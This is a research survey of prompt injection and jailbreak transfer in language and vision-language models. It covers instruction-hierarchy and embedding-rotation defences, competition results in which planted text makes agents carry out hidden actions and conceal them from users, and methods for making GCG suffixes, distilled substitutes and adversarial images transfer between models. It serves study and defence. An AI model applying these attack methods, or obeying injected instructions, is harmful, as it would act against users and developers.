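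To defend against planted commands, the researchers trained one model to mislead another by writing instructions into search results. They then trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer as if those instructions were absent. It became up to 63% more robust on the main tests and up to 34% more robust to kinds of attack absent from its training, including injections through tools other than web browsing. It also refused more harmless requests that resembled attacks, and the researchers expected that strong attacks would still work.

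Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the ranking as a procedure. It starts with the set $\mathcal{B}_0$ of all possible replies and goes through the system, developer, user and tool messages in that order. With $\mathcal{C}_i$ as the replies that satisfy the instructions from source $i$,

$$\mathcal{B}_i = \begin{cases} \mathcal{B}_{i-1} \cap \mathcal{C}_i & \text{if some reply satisfies both} \\ \mathcal{B}_{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

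Under this rule, the model ignores an instruction only if it conflicts with a more important one. The rule blocks a command to forward someone's emails when the user has forbidden it, but the landlord's instruction to call the flat the best in town is harder to exclude. If the traveller asked for a summary in under 100 words, the model can follow both instructions, and a literal reading of the rule requires it to. To ignore the landlord's instruction, the model has to infer that the traveller wanted an honest summary.

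Wallace and colleagues avoided the difficulty by treating every instruction in a web page or tool output as one to ignore. An agent can't always do this, because a programmer may well want it to follow the set-up instructions in a file.

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5 Mini on conflicts between instructions where a short program can judge the reply, such as by checking whether it reveals a secret PIN, while another model kept inventing new attacks. Average robustness on 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and robustness on OpenAI's internal set of prompt injections written in advance rose from 44% to 100%. Users' preference for the model's replies fell slightly. People who could refine their attacks still got the model to break the rules in 11.7% of tasks like those used in training, down from 36.2%, and a model trained to attack it succeeded more often as the attacker's training went on.

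Other successors change the ranking or the training examples. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) ranks instructions in five levels and penalises violations at the top more heavily. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) trains models on pairs of conflicting text-processing tasks, with the correct answers computed by a program.

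A model may score better after such training without tracking where text comes from. *The Illusion of Role Separation* (2025) reports that fine-tuning raised a model's resistance to one set of attacks from 10% to 90%, but the model had partly learned to recognise types of task. When a user's message asked for a grammar check, a task similar to the privileged ones in its training, the model obeyed the message instead of the system prompt. More varied training examples raised resistance to another kind of attack from 33% to 96%.

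Ye and colleagues think that leading models also mostly recognise familiar attacks. When they tested a hidden command to upload secrets, ordinary injections worked at most 2% of the time on all but one of the models. Adding forged reasoning raised the success rate to between 56% and 70%. Running their role probes on a model before and after hierarchy training would show whether the training changes how the model represents sources or only teaches it to recognise more attacks.

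### Marking data inside the architecture

Another remedy is to stop relying on distant markers and label every token. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, did this by giving each token two embeddings, one for use in instructions and one for use in data. The data embedding is the ordinary one rotated by 90 degrees, two numbers at a time:

$$(a, b) \;\rightarrow\; (-b, a)$$

Rotating the pair (3, 1) by 90 degrees gives (−1, 3). The two versions are at right angles, since $3 \times (-1) + 1 \times 3 = 0$, so the model receives different numbers for a word on a web page than for the same word in a request. The attacker can't undo the rotation, because the software applies it based on where the text came from.

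The researchers fine-tuned six open models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on about 52,000 harmless examples, with no attacks among them. They compared ASIDE with ordinary versions that had markers and an explanatory prompt. Separation on SEP rose by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points, with little loss of usefulness in most of the models. Average attack success on four sets of indirect injections fell as follows:

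| Test | Ordinary model | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text | 14.7% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, code | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| StruQ, familiar attacks | 45.6% | 28.1% |
| StruQ, unfamiliar attacks | 45% | 36% |

When the researchers gave only the planted tokens instruction embeddings, the model carried out the planted request almost twice as often, even though the request's wording and position were unchanged. This is good evidence that the missing label is a cause of injection.

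But labelling isn't enough. ISE, an earlier method that adds a learned offset to data embeddings, hardly reduced attacks. Probes could tell data from instructions perfectly in the first layer of the ISE model, but in later layers they did no better than on an ordinary model. With ASIDE, the distinction remained detectable through more layers. The model has to preserve the label through its layers and also learn what to do about it, which may be why more than a quarter of the StruQ attacks still worked.

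The same probes cast some doubt on Ye and colleagues' claim that the boundary between roles doesn't exist inside models. In ordinary models too, the probes reliably distinguished instructions from data after several layers, on prompts designed to rule out simple word cues. So at least these small models seem to contain some information about the source of a text, though the text's style may override it without erasing it.

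ASIDE also needs software that can identify in advance which text is data, as an email program can. The researchers tested it only on single exchanges and left longer conversations and rankings with more than two levels to future work.

### How often agents obey planted instructions

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a public competition that the security company Gray Swan held in late 2025. The competition wasn't independent of the developers, several of which sponsored it together with the UK AI Security Institute. OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta, whose models were among those tested, also helped design the scenarios. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. Attacks succeeded against all 13 models tested, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5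 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The success rate was 4.8% for agents using tools such as email or shopping services, 3.1% for agents operating a computer through its screen, and 2.5% for coding agents.

Attackers could see the conversation so far and knew which action they had to trigger, but they controlled only one piece of text. In most scenarios, the agent also had to hide the attack from the user in its final reply. In Nasr and colleagues' competition, the agent instead had to complete both the user's task and the attacker's. Most of the models in the Gray Swan competition ran without extended reasoning.

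Dziemian and colleagues call their success rates an upper bound for attacks in a single exchange, because real attackers usually know less about the conversation. But the rates may also be too low, since they include all failed attempts, even those by beginners. The results are less reassuring when counted by scenario. At least one attack worked on Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, and on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

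Forged reasoning had the highest success rate of the 27 strategies the researchers identified, as one would expect from Ye and colleagues' account. But its rate was only 4.3%, compared with 4.1% for telling the agent to stop its safety checks.

These figures are for models from late 2025. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan has since repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026.

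### Whether injection is a form of jailbreaking

Wallace and colleagues argue that jailbreaks and prompt injections both work because models don't give some instructions priority over others. Their main evidence is that training GPT-3.5 Turbo to rank instructions by source made it over 30% more resistant to jailbreaks, although the training contained none. But according to the paper's appendix, they put the test jailbreaks in the system message, the highest-ranked source, so ranking alone would not explain the resistance. The model may instead have become more cautious about text that looks like an attack, which would also explain why it refused harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks.

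Guo and colleagues make a stronger case. They put a safety policy in the system prompt, so that a harmful request conflicts with an instruction from another source. After training, unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. Forged reasoning also works both as a jailbreak and as an injection, so some attacks of both kinds exploit the same confusion about roles.

Zverev and colleagues distinguish following hidden instructions from producing harmful content. Safety training teaches a model to reject harmful content, but a landlord's hidden request for a confirmation email isn't harmful in itself. It is a problem only because of who made it, so training the model to refuse a wider range of dangerous requests wouldn't help. The competing objectives behind many jailbreaks needn't be involved either, because the model hasn't been trained to refuse such a request.

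Fixing one weakness wouldn't fix the other. A model that could always identify who wrote each line would ignore the landlord's instructions. But it could still name the murderer for the reader with the librarians' quiz, because he really is the user.

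## When text attacks transfer from one model to another

Zou and colleagues reported in 2023 that nonsense suffixes built on open models also worked on closed ones, with success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. But Meade, Patel and Reddy tested suffixes of this kind on 13 open models in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, a 2025 journal article, and found that they transferred poorly and inconsistently. Models trained by preference optimisation, which teaches a model from pairs of better and worse replies, were very hard to attack, even with suffixes built on those same models. Models that had only learned to imitate example replies were much easier.

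Developers who believe the first result have to assume that any attack found on an open model threatens their own, while those who believe the second might not worry much.

### Why the two results differ

The choice of models is one likely reason. Zou and colleagues suspected that their suffixes worked well against OpenAI's models because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's outputs. The suffixes hardly worked on Claude. Two open models from different companies may have as little in common as Vicuna and Claude.

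Preference optimisation can't be the whole reason. OpenAI also trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on people's preferences, yet the suffixes worked on them. Ball and colleagues, who attacked four open models with GCG, found no simple link either. Suffixes built for one request worked on other requests more often on Qwen 2.5 3B, which had gone through preference optimisation and reinforcement learning, than on Vicuna 13B, which had gone through neither. The comparison left out requests that a model answered without any suffix, including some on which Vicuna was weakest. Still, the details of this kind of training probably matter more than whether a developer does it at all.

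The attacks also differed in strength. GCG starts from a random choice, and Ball and colleagues ran it 100 times for each request, changing only the random seed. Some suffixes worked on many other requests, and some failed on the request they were built for but worked on others. Most had little effect, and in one test on Llama 3.2 1B, GCG suffixes succeeded in only 1.4% of 40,000 suffix-request pairs. Zou and colleagues built each suffix on many requests at once. They got their highest success rates by counting a request as answered if any of several suffixes worked, which raises the rate much as repeated tries do.

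Weak judges make transfer look more common than it is, while sampling too few answers can make it look less common. For nearly one in five of the attack prompts that Angell and colleagues tested, ten answers to the same prompt ranged from the lowest possible score to the highest. Meade and colleagues subtract the success rate without a suffix, which also lowers their figures, most of all for models that rarely refuse even without one.

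### Models that represent prompts alike

Angell and colleagues tried to find out why jailbreaks transfer between some models and not others. They hypothesized that a jailbreak exploits a flaw in how a model represents its input, so models with similar representations should share the flaw. They tested 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. To make the attack prompts, they applied 33 jailbreak methods to the 313 requests in StrongREJECT, which gave 10,329 prompts. They collected ten answers to each prompt from every model, about two million in total.

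The researchers compared each prompt's neighbourhood in different models, because they couldn't compare activations number by number. Llama 3.2 1B has 2,048 numbers in each activation and Llama 3.3 70B has 8,192, and even models of equal size may use the numbers differently. The researchers gave each model 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded its activation at the end of each prompt, four fifths of the way through the layers. A prompt's neighbours in a model were the 100 other prompts with the closest activations. A request for a pancake recipe might have other recipe requests as its neighbours in one model, and other short questions in another.

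Let $G_A$ be the set of all pairs of a prompt and one of its neighbours in model A, and $G_B$ the same for model B. The similarity of the two models is

$$m = \frac{|G_A \cap G_B|}{|G_A \cup G_B|}$$

If the models agree on 50 of the 100 neighbours of every prompt, their two lists together contain 150 different prompts, so the similarity is 50/150, or 0.33. Two random lists would have about one prompt in common, for a similarity of 0.005. Values above 0.5 were rare. The researchers used only harmless prompts so that the models' refusals wouldn't affect the result.

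They measured transfer by how well a jailbreak's strength on one model, the source, predicted its success on another, the target. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen attack prompt that worked on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen one that didn't. It is 0.5 if strength on the source doesn't help predict success on the target, and 1 if it predicts success perfectly. For each pair of models, they averaged the two values obtained by using each model as the source.

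No highly similar pair of models had a low value. Some dissimilar pairs also had high values, so similarity seems to be sufficient but not necessary for this kind of transfer. Among models with at least 14 billion parameters, the values followed similarity more closely.

These results rest on fewer independent comparisons than the paper's 380 pairs suggest. Twenty models give 380 pairs only if each pair is counted in both directions, and both measures are the same in either direction, so there are 190 distinct pairs. The trend for the larger models comes from only 15 pairs, three of which compare one 70-billion-parameter Llama with another. Models from one family also tend to share training data and safety training, so their jailbreaks may transfer for that reason rather than because their representations are similar.

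AUROC also measures something different from the success rates reported by Zou and colleagues and by Meade and colleagues. Suppose 2,000 of the prompts work on the source and only 20 work on the target. If those 20 are the strongest on the source, AUROC is almost 1, even though 99% of the successful attacks failed to transfer. When AUROC is high, an attacker can tell which of his attacks are most likely to transfer, but not how many will. Angell and colleagues' findings about similarity are therefore compatible with poor transfer in Meade and colleagues' sense.

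### Training a substitute on harmless answers

A correlation can't show that similarity causes transfer, so Angell and colleagues tried to increase the similarity themselves. They used distillation, in which one model (the student) learns to imitate the answers of another (the teacher). The teacher stood in for a closed model that an attacker wants to jailbreak. The teacher answered 52,000 instructions, all harmless. The student trained on these answers and on 5,120 of its own refusals of harmful requests, included to preserve its safety training.

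They did this with three pairs of models from different families. Llama 3.1 8B was the teacher for Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B for Llama 3.2 3B, and Gemma 2 27B for Qwen 2.5 14B. Similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42 in the last pair and by 0.10 to 0.12 in the other two, mostly early in training. Distillation within a family hardly changed the similarity, perhaps because such models had already learned from the same data or from one another.

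The researchers then took the attack prompts that were strong on the student and measured their average success on the teacher. This average rose during training for all three pairs, whatever threshold they used for a strong prompt. They also used GCG to build new suffixes on each student before and after distillation, and the suffixes built after distillation worked better on the teacher.

The first of these increases came from a change in which prompts counted as strong on the student. The teacher never changed, so every existing prompt worked on it exactly as well after the student's training as before. The prompts that counted as strong after training may have worked better on the teacher because the student had come to resemble it. But the 5,120 refusals may also have made the student harder to jailbreak, so that only unusually powerful prompts still counted as strong, and such prompts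 probably work better on most models. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by training the student on the same refusals and on harmless answers from an unrelated model.

The new suffixes are better evidence, because distillation changed the attacks themselves. The same doubt partly applies, since the researchers again compared only attacks that were strong on the student. They also acknowledge that they tested only three pairs of models, one training set-up and one kind of new attack.

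If the result holds up, it supports Zou and colleagues' guess about Vicuna, which is in effect a student of ChatGPT. The distillation experiment suggests that imitating harmless answers is enough for attacks to transfer, which we couldn't tell from Vicuna because it probably learned its refusals from ChatGPT too. This would be bad news for companies that keep their models' weights secret. They can look for accounts that send harmful requests, but an attacker who collects answers to harmless ones looks much like any other customer.

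### Personas and ciphers

In *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, the later version of the same paper, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2026) report that jailbreaks that give the model a persona transfer far more often than jailbreaks written in cipher. They suggest that attacks in ordinary language exploit representations the models share, while ciphers exploit quirks of individual models.

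A simpler possibility is that many of the models couldn't read the ciphers. GPT-3.5 Turbo couldn't make sense of most Base64 requests in Wei and colleagues' tests, and some of the models here are far smaller. StrongREJECT gives a garbled answer a low score, so if one model can decode a request and another can't, the attack fails to transfer even if the second model wouldn't have refused. Comparing only models that can all decode the cipher would show how much of the difference remains.

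The two causes of jailbreaks that Wei and colleagues proposed would also produce this pattern. Every chat model has the conflict that personas exploit, but the gaps that ciphers exploit depend on how each model was trained.

### What makes a suffix work on other requests

Suffixes built on the same model differ in whether they transfer, and similarity between models doesn't explain why. Ball and colleagues looked for an explanation in the suffix and the request. On each of four models (Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen 2.5 3B, Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 13B), they built 100 suffixes for each of JailbreakBench's 100 requests, or 10,000 per model. They tried every suffix on the 99 requests it wasn't built for, giving 990,000 combinations per model. They used Llama-3-70B to judge the replies, and a research assistant who checked 2,000 of its judgments agreed with 98.65% of them.

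For each combination, they measured the suffix push (away from the refusal direction), the orthogonal shift (at right angles to it) and the refusal connectivity, which belongs to the request alone and is the activation along the refusal direction before anyone adds a suffix. A logistic regression then estimated how each quantity is related to the probability $P$ that the suffix works:

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,(\text{connectivity}) + \beta_2\,(\text{push}) + \beta_3\,(\text{shift}) + \dots$$

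The dots stand for products of these quantities and for adjustments that allow some requests to be easier to jailbreak, and some suffixes to be more effective, than the three quantities predict. The researchers rescaled each quantity to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that the coefficients can be compared:

| | Qwen 2.5 3B | Vicuna 13B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
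| Refusal connectivity | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 (not significant) |
| Suffix push | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Orthogonal shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |

The 3.05 for Qwen means that raising push by one standard deviation multiplies the odds of success by $e^{3.05}$, or about 21, when the other two quantities are at their means. The fitted probability of success rises by a smaller factor, from about 3% to about 39% for a typical suffix and request with all three quantities starting at their means. Raising push by a second standard deviation brings it to about 93%.

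The same increase in push multiplies the odds by 37 on Llama 2 but by only 2.9 on Llama 3.2. The measured quantities account for 69% of the variance on Qwen but only 19% on Llama 3.2, so other factors must matter a good deal on Llama 3.2. On Vicuna, refusal connectivity had the largest effect. Requests to Vicuna varied most in how closely their activations aligned with the refusal direction, and Vicuna answered some harmful requests without any suffix. Orthogonal shift had a smaller effect, which was positive on some models and negative on others.

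The large coefficients for push are less informative than they look. A model that is about to comply probably has a low activation along the refusal direction whatever the reason, so a large push may be a sign that the suffix has worked rather than the reason it worked.

Deliberately changing the push is a better test, and it produced much smaller effects. Ball and colleagues added a term to GCG's objective that favours suffixes with more push and ran the search on Llama 3.2. The best of six settings raised the success rate from 1.4% to 2.1%, while the strongest settings lowered it to about 1%. The best setting of a similar term for orthogonal shift raised the number of successes from 29 to 53 out of 2,000. They also had Vicuna reword the requests, and wordings that activated the refusal direction more were slightly harder to jailbreak (correlations of −0.18 on Llama 3.2 and −0.08 on Qwen).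 These effects are all in the predicted direction, but they leave most of the difference between strong and weak suffixes unexplained.

The topic of a request has surprisingly little bearing on whether a suffix built for it, say for a request about forgery, also works on another request. The similarity between the two requests explained at most 4.8% of the variance in transfer when measured from the model's own activations, and at most 0.6% when measured with a separate model that compares sentences. This makes sense if a suffix mainly acts on refusal, which most harmful requests trigger whatever their topic. This finding doesn't conflict with the results on similar models, because here the comparison is between two requests given to the same model.

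### Why transfer can work in only one direction

Ball and colleagues also swapped suffixes between Llama 3.2 and Qwen. Suffixes built on Llama 3.2 worked on Qwen more often than the reverse. For transfer to Qwen, a one-standard-deviation increase in push multiplied the odds of success by about 3.8. For transfer to Llama 3.2, successes were so rare that they found no significant effects in the regression.

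This result comes from a single pair of small models, but similarity alone can't explain it. The similarity between Llama and Qwen is the same in both directions, yet attacks transfer more easily in one. Qwen may be easier to jailbreak. Demontis and colleagues found something like this in image classifiers, where a target with large gradients is vulnerable to attacks from any source.

It is also possible that the Llama suffixes were stronger, because a suffix may need to be stronger to jailbreak a resistant model than an easy one. Testing both sets of suffixes on a third model would help separate these possibilities. If the Llama suffixes also did better there, the source model would matter as well as the target.

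### Models that share a starting point

Many companies download an open model and fine-tune it for a purpose such as customer service. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who knows which open model a company started from but can't send any test prompts to the finished product. They used GCG to build jailbreaks on several open models and tried them on five fine-tuned versions of each model. Jailbreaks built on a version's own starting model transferred significantly better than those built on unrelated models. The paper calls the starting models "pretrained", but they had already gone through safety training.

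The transfer rate here is the share of all attack prompts that work on both the source and the target. If 30 of 100 prompts work on the source and 24 of those also work on the target, the rate is 24%, even though 80% of the prompts that worked on the source transferred. A low rate for an unrelated source could mean that GCG did badly on that source. This is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because each starting model was the best source for attacks on its own fine-tuned versions. If GCG's success on the source were the only cause, the same source would be best for every target.

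Tan and colleagues also asked whether an attacker could predict which jailbreaks would transfer. They trained a linear classifier on the starting model's activations, and it could separate jailbreaks that transferred from those that didn't. An attacker could get training examples by fine-tuning the open model on unrelated tasks. The researchers then used the classifier to guide the search for new jailbreaks, which transferred better than ordinary ones.

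The classifier may partly be detecting how strong a jailbreak is. A prompt that barely jailbreaks the starting model could easily stop working after fine-tuning changes the weights a little, while a stronger one is more likely to keep working. This would fit Angell and colleagues' finding that a jailbreak's strength on the source model predicts its success on the target. Testing the classifier on jailbreaks of equal strength would show whether it detects anything else.

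### Shared representations, shared gaps or weak targets

Much of this evidence fits three explanations of transfer. Models may represent inputs in similar ways, their safety training may have left the same gaps, or the target may simply be easy to jailbreak.

Angell and colleagues favour the explanation that attacks transfer because models share representations, and the distillation experiment is their best evidence. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) offers some support from models that take in images as well as text, reporting that attacks on these models' internal representations can transfer when the representations are sufficiently aligned. Huh and colleagues, who devised the nearest-neighbour measure, have proposed that models trained in different ways are converging on the same representations. If they are right, and if shared representations cause transfer, jailbreaks should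 transfer more easily as models improve.

The case for shared gaps comes from Wei and colleagues' account of safety training. Developers write similar examples of harmful requests, mostly direct ones, and may leave out the same kinds of indirect ones. Two models could then fail on the same prompt even if they represent it differently. Angell and colleagues argue that gaps in safety training can't fully explain transfer, because their student models learned only harmless answers from the teachers. This is reasonable, but gaps could still play a role, since student and teacher had each gone through safety training before the experiment and may have shared gaps from the start.

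Experiments within one model don't settle the question either. Even if different jailbreaks work through the same mechanism, as *Understanding Jailbreak Success* argues, two models could share that mechanism because of their pretraining or their safety training.

If some targets are weaker than others, that would explain why transfer between Llama and Qwen works mainly in one direction, and why Meade and colleagues found some models hard to attack from any source. It can't explain why Tan and colleagues found that attacks from a target's own starting model worked better than attacks from other models, because the target was equally weak in both cases. But a fine-tuned model inherits both the representations and the safety training of its starting model, so their experiment doesn't distinguish between the other two explanations.

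The explanations most plausibly concern different aspects of transfer. The target's resistance to attacks mostly determines how many jailbreaks succeed, while its resemblance to the source helps determine which ones do. This would reconcile the low transfer rates reported by Meade and colleagues with the high AUROC values for similar models. It does not settle whether the resemblance that matters comes from pretraining or from safety training.

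Researchers could test this by varying the two separately. They would take two pretrained models from different companies, A and B, and two sets of safety training examples, X and Y, with different gaps. X might leave out role play, for instance, and Y might leave out requests in verse. Training each model on each set gives four chat models. The researchers would build jailbreaks on A trained with X and try them on the other three:

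| Target | Shared with the source | If representations matter | If gaps matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trained with Y | Pretraining | High transfer | Low transfer |
| B trained with X | Safety examples | Low transfer | High transfer |
| B trained with Y | Neither | Low transfer | Low transfer |

So that weak targets don't distort the result, the researchers would adjust the amount of safety training until jailbreaks built directly on each target succeeded equally often. If attacks then transferred equally well to all three targets, neither kind of resemblance would matter much, and the target's weakness would be the best remaining explanation. Safety training might also change a model's representations, so they would need to confirm with the nearest-neighbour measure that the two versions of A still resemble each other more than either resembles B.

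## Why attacks through images and internal activations transfer less

Vision-language models take in both pictures and text and reply in text, so either can be used to jailbreak them. A picture jailbreak is easier to build than a text one, because pixels can change in small steps and tokens can't. But in 2024 two groups of researchers found that pictures that easily jailbroke the models they were built to attack had almost no effect on other models. This is surprising because adversarial pictures often transfer between image classifiers, and some text jailbreaks transfer between language models.

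### Two failed attempts

Most open vision-language models have three parts. An image encoder turns the picture into a list of vectors, a small network called a projector converts these into vectors the language model can take in alongside its token embeddings, and the language model writes the reply. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues studied more than 40 models that combine different encoders and language models in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024). They attacked 30 of them one at a time, searching for a single picture that would make the model answer many harmful requests. Every search succeeded within 500 gradient steps, but the pictures had little or no effect on any other model, even one with the same encoder or the same language model.

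Attacking several models at once often improves transfer, so the researchers also created images to attack three sets of eight models. Each image jailbroke all eight models in its set but none outside it. Jailbreaking eight models took about as many steps as jailbreaking one.

Pictures transferred only between near-copies. In one test, four models had the same parts and starting weights, but three had trained on extra data. A picture built on the first model raised the others' scores for harmful and helpful answers from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the first model itself. When the researchers attacked eight near-copies of a target together, the picture transferred almost completely. The exception was a target whose developers had trained the projector alone before training it together with the language model, and no picture transferred to it.

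Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, attacked Chameleon, a model without a projector that Meta trained on pictures and text together from the start. Software converts each picture into 1,024 tokens, which the model reads in the same sequence as the text. Gradients can't pass through this conversion, so the researchers replaced it with a smooth approximation. Their best picture got Chameleon-7B to give harmful answers to 72.5% of 80 requests they hadn't used to build it, compared with 2.5% without an attack. The pictures never worked on the larger Chameleon-30B. On LLaVA-1.6, which has a projector, the success rate rose from 8.8% to 10.0%, a difference of one request.

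This is weaker evidence against transfer than it seems. In tests with a separate picture for each request, the researchers removed the approximation and gave the pictures to Chameleon-7B normally. The success rate fell from 70.0% to zero for one type of picture and from 71.3% to 47.5% for the other. A picture that no longer works on the model it was built on is unlikely to work on another. Chameleon-30B was also hard to attack. It refused 98.8% of the plain requests, and GCG strings built on the smaller model succeeded at most 6.3% of the time. The comparison on LLaVA is more informative, because the best GCG string succeeded 41.3% of the time there.

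### The rotation argument

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues propose an explanation in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025). All language models receive the same text, so a text attack can work on many of them. An image reaches the language model only through a projector specific to that model. They argue that an adversarial image acts on the language model like a change to its activations, which should transfer only to models that represent things in the same way.

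They illustrate this with two networks that compute the same function. The first turns an input $x$ into a representation $\phi(x)$, a list of $H$ numbers, and multiplies it by a readout vector $w$ to get its output. The second rotates the representation with a matrix $Q$ and adjusts its readout to match:

$$f(x) = w^\top \phi(x) \qquad\qquad \tilde f(x) = (Q^\top w)^\top\, Q^{-1}\phi(x) = w^\top Q\,Q^{-1}\phi(x) = f(x)$$

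The rotations cancel, so both networks give the same output for every input, and an adversarial change to the input harms both equally.

Now suppose the attacker adds a vector $\delta$ directly to the representation. The first network's output changes by $w^\top\delta$, but the second's changes by $w^\top Q\,\delta$. If the length of $\delta$ is limited, he does most harm to the first network by pointing $\delta$ in the direction of $w$. The share of that harm that carries over to the second network is

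$$R = \frac{w^\top Q\,w}{\|w\|^2} = \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and its rotated copy $Qw$. At 60 degrees, half the harm carries over. At 90 degrees none does, and beyond that the attack pushes the second network's output in the opposite direction.

In a space with many dimensions, a random rotation almost always turns a vector by close to 90 degrees. The average size of $R$, ignoring its sign, is about

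$$\mathbb{E}\,|R| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

With 4,096 dimensions, this is about 1.2% of the original harm, and half the time the change is in the wrong direction. The chance that the effect on the second network is at least a tenth as large as on the first is less than three in a billion.

The algebra is right, but it doesn't explain why pictures and text should differ, since both are inputs. If two vision-language models gave the same reply to every combination of picture and text, a jailbreak picture would transfer perfectly between them, whatever their projectors did. The derivation also adds the same vector $\delta$ to both networks, whereas two real models turn the same adversarial picture into different vectors. The explanation therefore depends on a further claim that only experiments can test, that models react much more similarly to strange text than to strange pictures.

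### Attacks on activations

Gupta and colleagues first tested the idea on ten image classifiers with the same design (ResNet18), trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starting points. Adversarial changes to the pictures fooled the other classifiers about as often as the ones under attack, or slightly less often. Changes to the activations fooled the classifier under attack just as well but the others much less often, even when the researchers designed them to fool seven classifiers at once. Changes to the first layer's activations sometimes transferred, perhaps because the networks' representations haven't diverged much at that layer.

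For language models, the researchers used soft prompts, which are learned vectors placed before a request in place of token embeddings. These vectors can take any values, so a soft prompt usually matches no text that a user could type. The researchers trained soft prompts of 80 vectors on each of eight models and tested them on other models with embeddings of the same length. The soft prompts mostly failed to make the other models' answers more harmful. However, the training was unstable, and some soft prompts hardly worked even on the model they were trained on, which limits what can be concluded from the failures.

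Soft prompts did transfer between 13 versions of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The researchers made these versions by fine-tuning the model on three datasets and saving it at several points. Many soft prompts worked as well on another version as on the one they were made to attack. For the same text, the activations of two versions had an average cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for models from different developers.

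The researchers also compared models with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly two models arrange a set of texts, ignoring rotations. Some pairs of models from different developers scored as high as 0.99, although their cosine similarity was close to zero. Rotated copies of one model would give the same pattern, so that simple case may be more realistic for these pairs than it looks. However, a few very large activations can also produce a high CKA score.

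Angell and colleagues linked the transfer of text jailbreaks to a nearest-neighbour measure of similarity between models, which does not change when a model's representations are rotated. Text jailbreaks may therefore transfer between models that arrange their inputs similarly, even if their coordinates differ, while soft prompts seem to need models that use nearly the same coordinates.

### Is the projector to blame?

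The models in the 2024 study can be fooled by some attacks built on other models. Gupta and colleagues showed this by running GCG on 16 models from the same collection. They built each suffix on two models and tried it on the other 14 without an image. Success on the unseen models ranged from 0% to 100%, sometimes even for the same suffix. It tended to be higher when the models used to build the suffix had a language model from the same family as the target's. The image encoder made little difference.

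They then changed the projector's output vectors instead of the image's pixels, and these attacks did transfer. They conclude that the projector stops ordinary jailbreak images from transferring. Schaeffer and colleagues' exception supports this, because that target had the same encoder and language model as the attacked models and differed only in how its projector was trained.

But nobody could send such an attack as an image file, because the attacker has to write directly into the model's activations. The result also fits the idea of alignment less well than the researchers suggest. They found that no two models represented ordinary pictures similarly just after the projector, yet attacks at that point transferred. Transfer there may depend on whether the language models respond to incoming vectors in the same way. Models that started from the same language model might well do so, even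 if their projectors produce different vectors for the same picture.

The 2025 paper describes alignment between models' representations as sufficient for transfer, but allows that other conditions may be too. A later version, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, calls this alignment the deciding mechanism and reports that aligning the representations makes jailbreak images transfer again.

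The researchers acknowledge that real models differ by more than a rotation. *Vision-Language Models Fail to Generalize Across Modalities* reports that no linear transformation, of which rotation is one kind, can align a model's representations of pictures with its representations of text. This compares representations within one model, so it doesn't test the rotation argument directly, but it gives reason to doubt that simple transformations describe how models differ. More complicated differences could block transfer just as well, but they mean that the 1.2% applies to an idealised case and doesn't predict how often attacks transfer between real models.

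### Too much freedom in a picture

Schaeffer and colleagues had suggested another explanation. There are roughly $10^{100}$ possible suffixes of 20 tokens, but about $10^{1{,}900{,}000}$ possible images of 512 by 512 pixels. With so many images to choose from, a search can easily find one that exploits peculiarities of the model under attack. This would explain why jailbreaking eight models took no longer than jailbreaking one. If it is right, images should also transfer better when researchers restrict the search.

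Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, restricted it in two main ways. They shifted, rotated and resized the picture at random during the search, and they penalised sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. They also rewarded replies close in meaning to the target reply instead of insisting on its exact words. They built one picture on Qwen2-VL 7B and tried it on other open models. The text of each request also told the model how to begin its reply, which is a jailbreak in itself, so they tested the same wording without a picture. These are the success rates on AdvBench:

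| Attack | Qwen2-VL (source) | Qwen-VL | Qwen2.5-VL | LLaVA-1.6 | GLM-4.1V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording alone | 10.2% | 10.4% | 0.4% | 91.2% | 2.1% |
| With unrestricted picture | 63.3% | 27.7% | 2.3% | 80.0% | 9.4% |
| With restricted picture | 72.7% | 71.9% | 35.8% | 92.9% | 30.0% |

The unrestricted picture worked on its source model but rarely on Qwen2.5-VL and GLM-4.1V, much as in the 2024 experiments. The restricted picture worked on about a third of the requests to those two models. On LLaVA, the wording accounted for nearly all of the effect. On three small commercial models, GPT-4.1 nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, the average success rate was 32%, compared with 20% for plain requests. The wording may account for part of that increase.

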